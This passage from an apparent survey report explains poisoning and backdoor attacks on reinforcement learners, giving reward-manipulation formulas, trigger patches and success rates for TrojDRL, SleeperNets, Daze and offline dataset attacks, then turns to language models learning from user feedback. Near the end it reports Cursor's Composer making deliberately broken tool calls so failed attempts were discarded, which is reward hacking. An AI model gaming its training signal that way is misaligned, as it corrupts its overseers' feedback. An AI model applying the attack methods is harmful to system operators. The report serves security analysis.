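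Over 100,000 rounds on the chain, the agent was off target in 9,430 rounds under the fixed attack and about 30 under the adaptive attack. The comparison favored the adaptive attack, which had a limit of 1 per change, while the fixed attack had a limit of 0.2. A fairer test gave both kinds of attack a limit of 2. As the chain was lengthened from 3 to 12 states, the time needed grew exponentially for the best fixed attack and linearly for adaptive attacks. With a limit of 0.1, however, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones, so a tight limit on each change removes most of the benefit of watching the learner.

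This work counts the rounds in which the agent misses the target action, not the total change to the rewards. The fixed attack raises the target action's reward as well as lowering the others, so the total change keeps growing even while the agent takes the target action. The attack therefore does not keep corruption low in the sense used above. The safety guarantees also assume a step size that shrinks over time, not a constant one.

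Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions lead bad ones by a wide margin. The margin has to be wide compared with the changes that a filter would let through. Multiplying every reward by ten would not achieve this by itself if the attacker's permitted change also grew tenfold.

### Rewards that must stay in range

An attacker cannot cut a reward by 3, as in the earlier calculation, if the system accepts only rewards between 0 and 1. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this restriction can defeat an attacker who controls only rewards, even if the attacker knows the environment perfectly.

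Their example has two states, two steps per episode and two actions, *stay* and *move*. Staying earns a reward of 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, and moving earns 1 in either. The attacker wants the agent always to stay, but may falsify rewards only when the agent moves. An agent that starts in state 1 and stays for both steps collects 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it moves first and then stays, the attacker can reduce the reward for the move no lower than 0. The agent still collects 0.6 for staying in state 2, which is 0.1 more than it gets by always staying.

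The outcome depends on the rule that the attacker may not corrupt the target action in any state. If every episode began in state 1, the agent would see state 2 only after disobeying, so without the rule the attacker could also cut the 0.6 and would corrupt data only on those rare visits. If episodes sometimes begin in state 2, the agent stays there when it obeys, and the attacker would have to corrupt data in each of those episodes.

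An attacker who can only swap the agent's actions fails in the same example. The attacker wants the agent to stay and can make it stay whenever it tries to move, but then trying to move earns exactly as much as choosing to stay, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

An attacker who can change both actions and rewards can always succeed. Whenever the agent chooses an action other than the target, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The agent's choice then leads to the same states as the target action but earns no reward. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment, and the total corruption grows like √T against learners whose regret also grows like √T. Rangi and colleagues also show that no attack whose total corruption grows more slowly can work against every such learner, because at least one learner built to tolerate corruption withstands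 it.

If rewards have no fixed range, an attacker can succeed by falsifying rewards alone, and the corruption needed is again about √T. The attacker has to estimate the rewards but doesn't need to learn where actions lead. For each action it doesn't want the agent to take, it reports a reward so low that no later gain could make up for it. Clipping rewards to a fixed range rules out such extreme values, but it does not protect every environment.

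### When one reward cannot move alone

All these attacks assume the attacker can set each reward independently. Agents with many states cannot learn about each one separately, so they describe states by shared features. Changing the agent's estimate of one action's value then changes its estimates for others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows when this makes it impossible for a reward attack to succeed with little corruption.

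They study *linear MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. In a linear MDP, a list of *d* numbers φ(s, a) describes each state and action, and at each step *h* of an episode

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h

P_h(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) P_h⁽ⁱ⁾(s′)

The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights θ_h. The next-state distribution is a mixture of *d* fixed distributions, with the features as the proportions. Q-values are therefore also weighted sums of the features. The feature vector φ has length at most 1, and θ_h has length at most √d. Only these relationships have to be linear, and the features themselves can be as complicated as a neural network can make them. A table of states and actions is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

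Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues test whether an attacker can force a target policy π† with little corruption by looking for poisoned weights θ†_h that maximize the gap ε under three constraints. Q† stands for the Q-values under the poisoned rewards.

| Constraint | In words |
|---|---|
| Q†_h(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†_h(s, a) + ε for every a ≠ π†(s) | The target action beats every alternative by at least ε |
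| φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h | The target action keeps its true reward, so obedience costs the attacker nothing |
| ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d | The poisoned weights are no longer than a linear MDP allows |

The margin and true-reward constraints apply only in states that the target policy can reach at step *h*. The attacker can change rewards freely in other states, because an agent that follows the target policy never reaches them at that step. The problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

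The largest achievable gap is ε*. If ε* is positive, an attack can succeed with little corruption. If it is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the environment *intrinsically robust* for that target. At zero, the target can at best tie with an alternative, so nothing drives the learner to settle on it.

A small example with three news stories shows how shared features can block an attack. Each episode is a single choice of story, so transitions don't matter. Each story has two features, its amounts of politics and sport: (1, 0) for a politics story, (0, 1) for a sports story and (0.4, 0.4) for a short round-up. The true reward weights are 0.6 for politics and 0.4 for sport, so the reward is 0.6 for the politics story, 0.4 for the sports story and 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.4 for the round-up.

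Suppose the attacker wants the agent to choose the round-up. The round-up's reward must stay at 0.4, which is 0.4 times the sum of the two weights, so the weights must still add up to 1. If the attacker lowers the politics weight to 0.3, for example, the sports weight must rise to 0.7. At least one single-topic story therefore always earns 0.5 or more. An even split keeps the higher of their two rewards as low as possible, but the round-up still earns 0.1 less than either story, so ε* is −0.1.

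The attacker could ignore the constraint and report 0 for both single-topic stories. An agent that mostly showed the round-up would then have thousands of true records implying that the weights add up to 1. It would keep expecting at least 0.5 from one of the single-topic stories and keep trying them, and the attacker would have to falsify the result each time. The total corruption needed would grow in proportion to T.

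Promoting the sports story is easier because it contains no politics, so the attacker can cut the politics weight to 0 without changing the story's reward. The politics story then appears to earn 0 and the round-up 0.16, while the sports story still earns its true 0.4. Whether an attack on these three stories can succeed therefore depends on which one the attacker promotes. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, had already found this condition for bandits: the attacker should lower the rival actions' rewards only in directions that leave the target's reward unchanged. In environments with several steps, the calculation must also include future rewards and the states that the target policy reaches.

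Limiting the length of the weights constrains an attacker less than limiting the rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a gap of −0.1 for the two-state example of Rangi and colleagues, but that figure assumes the poisoned rewards stay between 0 and 1. Under the length constraint alone, the attacker could report a reward of −1 for moving, which is enough to make staying look better. A system that clips its rewards may therefore withstand attacks that need little corruption according to the test as written above.

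### The proof, and which learners it covers

One direction of the proof shows that a positive gap makes an attack possible with little corruption. The attacker solves the program and reports φ(s, a) · θ†_h whenever the agent departs from the target policy. When the agent follows the policy, the true reward already matches the poisoned weights, so the attacker leaves it unchanged. The agent therefore sees one consistent environment in which each departure loses at least ε*. The number of departures is at most the agent's regret divided by ε*, which is o(T). Each departure requires a limited amount of corruption, so the total corruption is also o(T).

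The other direction shows that a negative gap rules out an attack that is cheap against every no-regret learner. For this, one learner that resists is enough. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, a standard method that fits Q-values to past records by regression and adds a bonus to actions about which it has little data. Suppose a cheap attack did make it follow the target in nearly every episode:

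1. The log would contain a number of records proportional to T for every state and action along the target policy's path.
2. The total poison is only o(T), so its average effect on those records would shrink to nothing, and the learner's estimates along the path would approach the truth.
3. Each time the learner chose the target action, its estimate plus bonus would be at least as high as for any alternative. As the bonus for the well-known target action shrank, the estimate alone would have to hold its own.
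4. From the learner's estimates, one could then construct weights that satisfy all three constraints with a gap of at least zero. This contradicts the assumption that the largest possible gap is negative.

The proof uses a version of LSVI-UCB that regularizes its weights more strongly than the standard version. It is still a no-regret learner, but the stronger regularization slows its learning, and its regret bound grows like T^(3/4).

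An environment rated intrinsically robust does not protect every learner. A learner that ignored the three stories' features and kept a separate average for each story would be easy to steer to the round-up, because reports of 0 for the other two would not affect its estimate for the round-up. The example still counts as intrinsically robust, because an environment is attackable only if a small amount of corruption is enough to steer every no-regret learner. The protection depends on both the environment's features and a learner that uses them, so an operator who changes the learner may lose it.

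A vulnerable rating applies more broadly, to every no-regret learner. Most deep reinforcement learners have no proven limit on their regret, so for them even this half of the theorem is a prediction that needs testing.

### How well the prediction held up

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their program on three control tasks, MountainCar, HalfCheetah and Pendulum. None is a linear MDP, so they used a separate algorithm to learn an approximate linear representation of each. Because that algorithm's training is partly random, some runs on the same task produced representations with positive gaps and others produced representations with negative gaps. The researchers collected 100 of each kind per task. They then attacked a learner in each representation for up to 20,000 episodes, using full knowledge of the representation. They also ran the test on Frozen Lake, the small grid with holes.

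They measured success in two ways. They fitted a straight line to the attacker's total cost over the first 500 episodes and checked whether the later total fell below that line. They also checked whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Task | Attacker's aim | Rated vulnerable: cost slowed | Rated vulnerable: aim reached | Rated robust: cost did not slow | Rated robust: aim missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
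| HalfCheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Head for the opposite hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum sideways | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Frozen Lake | Never reach the goal | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

In the three control tasks, attacks succeeded against 97 to 100% of the representations rated vulnerable and failed against 88 to 95% of those rated robust. This is good evidence that the program separates easy targets from hard ones. But it was more often wrong about the representations it rated robust, which is the worse error for a defender. In MountainCar, attacks succeeded against 12 of the 100 representations rated robust.

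How the researchers obtained the two groups also leaves some doubt about the cause. They stopped training early and tuned its settings by hand until they had enough of each kind. A poorly trained representation could make any policy hard to learn, including the attacker's, which would look like robustness. Comparing how well agents in both groups learned the original task without an attacker would help separate the two explanations.

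The guarantee also covers only the learned representation. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state that it may not hold for the original environment, and a different training run can reverse the rating. They measured this sensitivity on artificial linear MDPs with 20 states, five actions, ten features and ten steps. When ε* was more than 0.1 from zero, moderate noise in the reward weights almost never changed the rating. When ε* was within 0.1 of zero, accuracy fell from 98% without noise to 73% at a noise level of 0.1 and 60% at 0.2. Noise in the transition probabilities changed no ratings, but even slight noise in the features reversed many. An operator would have to learn the features from data, so a rating deserves little trust when ε* is near zero.

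The test also covers only one target policy and one kind of corruption. An attacker who cannot force a policy with little corruption may accept a similar one, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to sets of policies that visit the same states. A defender has to test policies that visit different states separately, and so needs a list of the behaviours they want to prevent. A robust rating does not rule out attacks that use false next states, changed actions or entirely invented transitions.

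### Attacking without knowing the environment

The attacker in the main theorem knows the true rewards and transition probabilities. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe a black-box attack in two stages. For the first √T or so episodes, the attacker uses false rewards to make the target policy look best, and meanwhile records the true ones. It then uses those records to calculate a fixed penalty for each disobedient action, large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by it. The total cost is at most of the order

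d^(3/2) H^(5/2) S T^(3/4)

apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states. This grows more slowly than T, so the attack is cheap by the formal definition.

The bound applies only if the learner builds a model of the environment and acts on the most optimistic plausible version of it. The attacker must know a set of states that the agent never leaves, whatever it does, and the data must be varied enough to estimate values throughout that set. Both stages must achieve a margin of order 1/S. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that the learner's regret stays low after the attacker switches from the first stage to the second.

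Even where these conditions hold, the bound is far too loose to estimate how much corruption a real attacker needs. With the ten features, ten steps and 20 states of the artificial environments above, the factor in front of T^(3/4) is 200,000. An attack on rewards between 0 and 1 can change them by at most 1 per step, or 10T over T episodes, and the bound falls below 10T only after more than 10¹⁷ episodes. If the attacker's calculations fail, another method might still succeed, so the failure does not show that the environment is robust.

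## How much corruption did experiments on games and control tasks need?

Theory describes how the amount of corruption an attack needs grows over very long training, but it gives little idea of what an attacker would have to do to a particular agent. In experiments, researchers measure this directly by training the same kind of agent on clean data and on poisoned data and comparing its *return*, the total reward it collects in an episode. Nearly all these experiments use video games and simulated robots, where training is cheap and a crash does no harm.

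### Penalising the agent's own choices

In 2022, Xu and colleagues tested a reward attack that an attacker who knows very little can carry out. Before training, the attacker picks an arbitrary action for every state. Whenever the agent takes that action, or one close to it, the attacker subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward. In many states the agent loses little by avoiding the penalised action. But in some states that action is the right one, such as the only turn that leads out of a maze, and an agent that never takes it can't do well afterwards.

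The experiments tested the attack on eight simulated tasks. In four tasks with a short list of actions, such as balancing a pole, the attack targeted two variants of DQN (deep Q-network), which learns Q-values with a neural network. In four robot tasks, it targeted soft actor-critic (SAC), TD3 and DDPG, which all use replay buffers, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which improves its policy from fresh batches of experience and then discards them.

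On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the damage grew with the share of steps corrupted. Without an attack, both TD3 and SAC reached a return of about 3,500. Neither suffered noticeably when the attacker could change 0.1% of the rewards. TD3's best return at any point in training fell to 2,845 at 0.5%, 159 at 1% and 23 at 2%. SAC did better at 1%, with 2,220, but fell to 55 at 2%. These figures are averages over ten runs.

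Corrupting a small share of steps was enough because the agent soon learns to avoid the penalised actions. Attacks on no-regret learners need little corruption for the same reason. In MountainCar, agents rarely took the penalised actions after the first few rounds of training.

Cruder attacks with the same number of corrupted steps had almost no effect. When the attacker applied the change at random moments, SAC still reached 3,492 at the 2% limit, because random changes lower the value of every action equally without changing their ranking. Reversing the sign of 1% of the rewards left SAC unharmed and cut TD3's return only to 3,157. A developer who tests a learner against attacks like these could easily and wrongly conclude that it is robust.

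The penalties were large. In Hopper each one was 25, while a good policy earns about 4 per step. Xu and colleagues set the penalty above the normal range of the average reward because a smaller one might not affect any learner. Clipping rewards would remove most of each penalty, so the experiment does not show that 1% is enough with clipping.

The attack sometimes failed, including against one of the DQN variants in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. Xu and colleagues suggest that this variant may not have learned efficiently enough for their reasoning to apply.

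They also reran the earlier attack of Sun and colleagues, using its published code, against PPO on Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot. They used the version in which the attacker knows the learning algorithm but not the agent's parameters. It reduced the average return during training from 30.1 to 25.5, while the penalty attack reduced it to 14.8 under the same limits and took about a fiftieth of the computing time. When the attacker already had a good policy for the task and penalised the actions it recommended, the return fell to −2.2. The penalty attack can only make an agent worse. In 2023, *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* took up the aim of teaching an agent a chosen behaviour.

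### An agent that fails in one place

In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent to play normally until it reached a particular state and then make a chosen mistake. Their attacker changes only the observations (screen images in Atari games), not the rewards or actions. It may alter each colour value by at most 1 or 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is very hard to see.

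Each batch of training data moves the network's parameters in some direction. The attacker calculates the direction that would make the agent choose the wrong action in the target state, then adjusts the images until the ordinary update moves the parameters that way. The attacker needs the agent's current parameters to do this and, because PPO discards old experience, has to repeat the calculation as training goes on.

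In Breakout, changes of 1 were enough to make agents settle on any of the game's four actions in the chosen state. This was an easy target because clean agents picked all four about equally often there. Seaquest was harder, as it has 18 actions and clean agents usually chose to move up and right while firing. With about a quarter of the observations altered by up to 8, poisoned agents took the attacker's action with a probability between 66% and 93%, depending on the action. Three of the four sets of agents also scored 44% to 50% less than clean agents overall, so the poisoning harmed their play outside the chosen state too.

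In another test, the signal was a faint pattern of vertical lines that covered a quarter of the screen and could appear in any state. When the attacker altered 5% of the observations in Breakout, the agent had at least a 97% probability of taking the attacker's action whenever the lines were present.

All of these results depended on access to the agent's parameters. When Foley and colleagues calculated the changes using a separate agent and applied them to the victim's data, the victim never took the action the attacker wanted, even though they altered every observation by up to 8.

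### Backdoors planted during training

A simpler way to plant a backdoor is to show the agent the signal during training and reward it for the target action. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues were the first to do this with a deep reinforcement learner, in *TrojDRL* (2019). They trained an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a value estimate together, on six Atari games. The attacker added a 3×3-pixel patch to the corner of the screen in 20,000 of the 80 million training states, or 0.025%. In those states, it set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise.

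The poisoned agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when they saw the patch. When the patch was always visible in Breakout, a poisoned agent lost a life after about 25 frames on average, while a clean agent lasted 723. Without the patch, the poisoned agents lasted about as long as the clean one.

Later tests showed that that result depended heavily on Atari. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, reran TrojDRL against PPO agents in six environments, using a version that could not alter the agent's actions. It still succeeded more than 98% of the time in two Atari games, but only 57% of the time in Highway Merge, a driving simulation. In Car Racing it succeeded 73% of the time, but it also cut the agent's return in ordinary driving to 27% of normal. BadRL, a 2023 attack that poisons only the states where the target action would do the most damage, succeeded 0.2%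 of the time in Highway Merge. This may understate BadRL's effectiveness, because Rathbun and colleagues used a simple hand-made signal instead of the optimised one its designers used.

The weakness of TrojDRL is that its fixed reward has to compete with the future. Suppose the target action causes a crash that costs the agent 5 in later reward. Obeying the signal then brings +1 − 5 = −4, and ignoring it brings −1, so the agent learns to ignore it. The SleeperNets attack removes this competition. It waits until an episode is over, picks some steps to poison and adds the signal to their observations. At each poisoned step *t*, it changes two rewards:

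r_t ← ±c − αγV(s_{t+1})

r_{t−1} ← r_{t−1} − γr_t + γV(s_t)

V(s) is the discounted reward the agent actually collected from state *s* onwards in that episode. The first line gives +c for the target action and −c for any other, then subtracts the future reward, and α sets how much of it to remove. If α is 1, the agent's total from that step is +c or −c, whatever happens next. The second line corrects the reward of the step before, so that the agent doesn't learn to seek or avoid situations where the signal appeared.

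SleeperNets achieved 100% success in all six environments with at most 0.5% of observations poisoned, and the agents' ordinary returns stayed at or above 96.5% of normal. The poisoning rate includes only the observations that carry the signal. The attack also changes the reward preceding each of these observations, so the share of records changed can be twice as high.

The drawback for the attacker is the size of the changes. If the agent expects 50 in future reward and γ is 0.99, the false reward is about −50. The published successes also come from the best of several settings, and milder settings often failed. In Car Racing, success was 22% to 23% when the attack did not subtract future reward and 97% to 100% when it subtracted all of it. In Highway Merge, with *c* at 5, success was only about 30%. *SleeperNets* acknowledges that a victim who scans for outlying rewards might detect the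 attack.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested attacks whose falsified rewards had to stay within the normal range. In the Atari game Q*bert, where rewards run from 0 to 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets both produced obvious spikes outside that range, even though TrojDRL's went only as low as −1. Both became less successful when restricted to the range. A new attack called Q-Incept, which falsifies actions as well as rewards, still succeeded under the limit. Clipping rewards therefore weakens the older attacks but does not rule out backdoors.

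The latest attack in this line does not change rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker wrote the simulator in which the victim trains its agent. Many robotics simulators receive actions and return states, while the victim's own code computes the rewards, so this attacker can neither see nor change them.

The Daze attack occasionally adds the signal to the agent's observation. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for several steps. Random actions are nearly always worse than the agent's own, so the agent learns to take the target action when the signal appears. Every reward correctly reflects what happened, so no check on rewards would find anything wrong. The mismatch is between the action the agent chose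 and the one the simulator carried out, as with the push on the steering wheel in the earlier example.

With Daze's signal in 1% of states, PPO agents in three simulated robot tasks took the target action 92% to 99% of the time and kept close to their normal returns. In Hopper, the random actions affected a further 0.3% of steps. In four Atari games, with the signal in 0.3% of states, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. In the robot tasks, TrojDRL succeeded 20% to 66% of the time and SleeperNets 0% to 8%. This comparison favours Daze, because TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for short lists of actions and Daze's developers adapted them to continuous movement. The robot tasks also used a very clear signal, an extra number in the observation that marked poisoned states.

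Daze requires control of the environment, which an attacker who can only access a deployed agent's logs does not have. The attack matters most for agents that train in third-party software before deployment.

### Datasets that people share

With an offline log, the attacker can search for the records that matter most. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack on the rarest behaviour in the data. The attacker groups similar state-action pairs into a few clusters, which turns every five steps into a sequence of cluster labels. The attacker then merges repeated labels, finds the rarest sequences and slightly alters their states and actions to make them resemble common sequences.

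The argument for targeting rare behaviour starts from a ratio *C*, which is how often the learned policy takes an action in a state divided by how often that state-action pair appears in the log. A high *C* means that the policy relies on pairs with little data in the log. If *C* is 2 at every step, the ratio for a sequence of five steps can reach 2⁵, or 32, and the upper bound on the learner's error grows in proportion. A loose upper bound allows large errors but doesn't show that they occur, so the evidence for the attack has to come from the experiments.

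Those experiments changed 1% of the data, altering each value by at most 5%, and tested four offline learners on three robot tasks and a driving simulator. Conservative Q-learning's return in Walker2d, the two-legged robot, fell from 3,132 to 438. Across all learners and tasks, return fell by an average of 83%, or 90% if the attacker first trained its own agent on the clean data and used it to group the records. Raising the poisoning rate to 5% lowered the Walker2d return only slightly further, to 322.

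Some of these results are hard to explain. Behaviour cloning lost 89% of its return in Hopper when only 1% of the records were altered, yet the much more widespread random noise in Yang and colleagues' tests barely affected it. A targeted attack should do more damage than noise, and a robot that has never seen how to recover from a stumble may well fall. Missing examples cannot be the whole explanation, though, because deleting the rare sequences did less harm than altering them.

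In another test, the attacker had access to only 1% of the Walker2d data, yet conservative Q-learning lost 70% of its return at the lowest poisoning rate. That rate presumably refers to the accessible data, since the same test also used a rate of 5%, and an attacker with access to 1% of a dataset can't alter 5% of it. If so, changing one record in 10,000 by at most 5% was enough to cause the loss. Such a strong claim needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

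Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, planted a backdoor in a set of driving demonstrations for Car Racing while leaving the action labels correct. They added a red patch of three by three pixels to some of the frames in which the driver accelerated, and the trained policy came to associate the patch with accelerating. Marking 5% of those frames, or 2.31% of the dataset, raised the share of patched frames in which the policy accelerated from 31% to 96%. The poisoned policy scored 839 in ordinary driving, against 841 for a clean policy. The attacker had to edit the dataset but, unlike in the visual attack of Foley and colleagues, did not need to know anything about the model later trained on it.

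Control over single actions did not always do much harm. When the patch appeared in 100 randomly chosen frames, the score fell only from 833 to 795, because accelerating on a straight road is harmless. When the attacker showed it only in frames where the policy had high confidence in a different action, the average score fell to −4,732, though results varied widely between runs. A fixed patch of random-looking noise, which is harder to notice, gave 80% control, and even well-timed use lowered the score only to 577. To judge how harmful a backdoor is, readers therefore need to know when the attacker can show the signal as well as the success rate.

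Backdoors are also possible in offline learners that do use rewards. *CS-GBA* poisons at most 5% of the records, half the rate of BAFFLE, an earlier attack that picks its records at random. CS-GBA gives the poisoned records a high but ordinary reward, such as the 75th percentile, which clipping would not change.

None of these offline learners collects new data, so their figures do not apply directly to an agent that keeps learning. An online agent that starts falling over produces accurate records of its falls, and its operator can see the return drop. The agent may also revisit the rare situations that the attacker had disguised as it explores. The attacker cannot search for rare sequences in a log that does not exist yet. These differences should make it harder to cause a general collapse online with so little poisoned data.

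A backdoor is more likely to survive further training, because new records correct it only if they contain the patch and the true reward for the action it triggers. If the patch never appears in ordinary operation, the agent can learn from true experience for a long time without seeing evidence against the backdoor, although continued training may gradually weaken it. Systems that retrain periodically on stored logs are closer to the offline case.

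### The three measures side by side

The table gives one result for most attacks and two for Foley and colleagues. The attack cost is an upper bound based on each study's limits on the number and size of changes, averaged over all training records so that long and short runs are comparable. The attacks from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest because later ones need less access or smaller changes.

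| Study, task and learner | Poisoning rate | Largest single change | Attack cost per record | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues, 2019: Atari, actor-critic | 0.025% | 2 in reward; a 3×3 patch | 0.0005 in reward | Target action 99–100% of the time |
| Xu and colleagues, 2022: Hopper, TD3 | 1% | 25 in reward | 0.25 in reward | Return falls from 3,502 to 159 |
| Foley and colleagues, 2022: Breakout with watermark, PPO | 5% | 8 of 255 per colour value | 0.4 per colour value | Target action at least 97% likely |
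| Foley and colleagues, 2022: Seaquest, one state, PPO | About 25% | 8 of 255 per colour value | 2 per colour value | Target action 66–93% likely |
| Rathbun and colleagues, 2024 (SleeperNets): Highway Merge, PPO | 0.5% | No limit on reward | No limit | Target action 100% of the time |
| *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage*, 2025: Walker2d, conservative Q-learning | 1% | 5% of state and action values | About 0.05% of those values | Return falls from 3,132 to 438 |
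| Kalra and colleagues, 2025: Car Racing, behaviour cloning | 2.31% | A 3×3 patch | 0.002% of all pixels | Target action in 96% of patched frames |
| Rathbun and colleagues, 2026 (Daze): Hopper, PPO | 1%, plus 0.3% random actions | An extra flag in the state; a replaced action | None in reward | Target action 94% of the time |

### Is a few per cent enough?

Most of the table fits the common summary that poisoning a few per cent of the data is enough, and several attacks need far less. Exceptions include Seaquest, BAFFLE (10%), and *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, which altered 10% of a fine-tuning buffer. More importantly, the poisoning rate is a poor predictor of damage. In Hopper, changing 2% of rewards at random had no effect on SAC's performance, while changing 2% by the same amount at chosen moments destroyed it.

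Percentages also don't show how many records an attacker has to corrupt. TrojDRL corrupted 0.025% of the 80 million states its agents trained on, which is 20,000 records. The attack that crippled TD3 in Hopper corrupted 1% of 600,000 records, or 6,000. TrojDRL therefore changed more than three times as many records despite its far lower rate, which matters to an attacker who has to produce each one with a fake click or a planted review.

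Only Foley and colleagues' attack requires reading the agent's parameters, but the others require access to the training process. Xu and colleagues' attacker has to intercept rewards as they arrive, and the SleeperNets attacker has to have broken into the computer that runs the training. In *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vyas (2025) criticises earlier backdoor research for typically assuming full control of the training pipeline. Vyas shows that an attacker can succeed by corrupting only the rollout buffer, which holds an agent's recent experience until the next update. This requires less access than full control, but still far more than an ordinary user has.

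Two of the best-known results, the collapse in Hopper and SleeperNets' perfect score, depended on large reward changes, so neither attack is likely to work as published if the operator clips rewards. The backdoors of Q-Incept, Daze and Kalra and colleagues do not depend on extreme rewards, and neither does the attack on rare sequences, so a few per cent corruption can still be enough when rewards are clipped. However, in none of these studies did an outsider cause a general collapse in an online agent with clipped rewards by corrupting 1% of those rewards.

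Every figure in the table also comes from simulation. Rathbun and colleagues moved agents poisoned by Daze onto two real robots, and one robot crashed when the signal appeared. But their success rates of 92% and 93% for these tasks were measured in simulation, and the hardware evidence consists of demonstrations and speed recordings from two runs.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) measured the success of backdoor attacks on physical robots that navigate with several kinds of sensor. Earlier attacks had limited effect, and BadRL reached a 57% success rate. An attacker can put a printed patch in front of a camera but cannot control the other sensors' readings at that moment, which can stop the backdoor from activating. A new attack designed for this problem did better than all the earlier ones, and its poisoned robots still reached their goal without a collision in 89% of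 trials when no patch was present.

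## What happens when a language model learns from its users?

Most of the attackers in those experiments had to break into a training process or supply a dataset, but when a chatbot learns from its users, anyone with an account can add to the training data. The language model is the agent. Its state is the conversation so far, its action is the answer it writes, and its reward comes from the user's reaction. The user therefore controls the reward and much of the state.

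### How a reaction becomes a reward

Some services ask users for feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Others infer it from behaviour. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a code-completion plugin that reports success if the user presses Tab to accept a suggestion, and failure if the user makes a different edit or lets ten seconds pass. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) takes feedback from the conversation itself, counting a correction, a request for clarification or a rephrased question as negative. This signal is noisy, because people also rephrase questions when they change their minds.

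The standard way to learn from such reactions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts by training a *reward model*, a separate network that gives each answer a score *r*. The scores have to predict which of two answers people prefer, usually through the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The language model then learns to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from a *reference model*, usually the version from before this training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) learns from single upvotes and downvotes, so it doesn't need comparisons.

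Suppose 90 users prefer answer A to a question and 10 prefer answer B. The scores that best fit these votes are 2.2 apart, and an attacker would need 81 false votes for B to put it ahead. With 900 votes for A and 100 for B, the attacker would need 801. This calculation leaves out votes on other questions, which can have some effect in a real language model because the same parameters produce every answer.

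Raters can also gain influence without lying about which answer they prefer. Suppose one rater mildly prefers answer A to answer B and picks it in 60% of comparisons, while another picks it in 20%. The average is 40%, so B gets the higher score. If the first rater always picks A, the average rises to 60% and A wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports that Kleine Buening and colleagues proved in 2026 that raters can steer RLHF by misreporting in this way. It adds that when raters always choose the answer they prefer, however slightly, RLHF approaches a voting rule that gives nobody a reason to misreport.

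### A new version every five hours

Operators often collect feedback for a long time before training on it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, is the exception mentioned earlier that trains its coding model, Composer, every five hours. Jackson and colleagues (March 2026) describe a cycle that starts with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's parameters. Cursor then tests the new version and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse.

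This is close to online learning. Users usually react within an hour of an edit, and nearly all the data in each cycle come from the version being trained. Old records aren't reused as they would be with a replay buffer, so a false record directly affects about one update. The change it causes can last longer if later records don't counteract it. The short cycle also lets an attacker see within a day whether the model has changed.

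Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare versions given to different groups of users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Live feedback is only part of Composer's training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions, with rewards for code that is correct, concise and well engineered.

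During live training, Composer called tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example that contained a broken call. A discarded example could never bring a negative reward, so Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose a genuine attempt at a hard task succeeds 30% of the time, and success earns 1 and failure −1. The attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call in effect earns 0, so training favours the broken call. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as failures.

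A flaw in the pipeline, not an attacker, had contaminated the training signal, as the error codes did in the Google outage. In this case every record that reached the learner was true, and the harm came from the missing ones. A filter meant to keep poison out could cause the same problem if the agent can learn to produce records that the filter drops.

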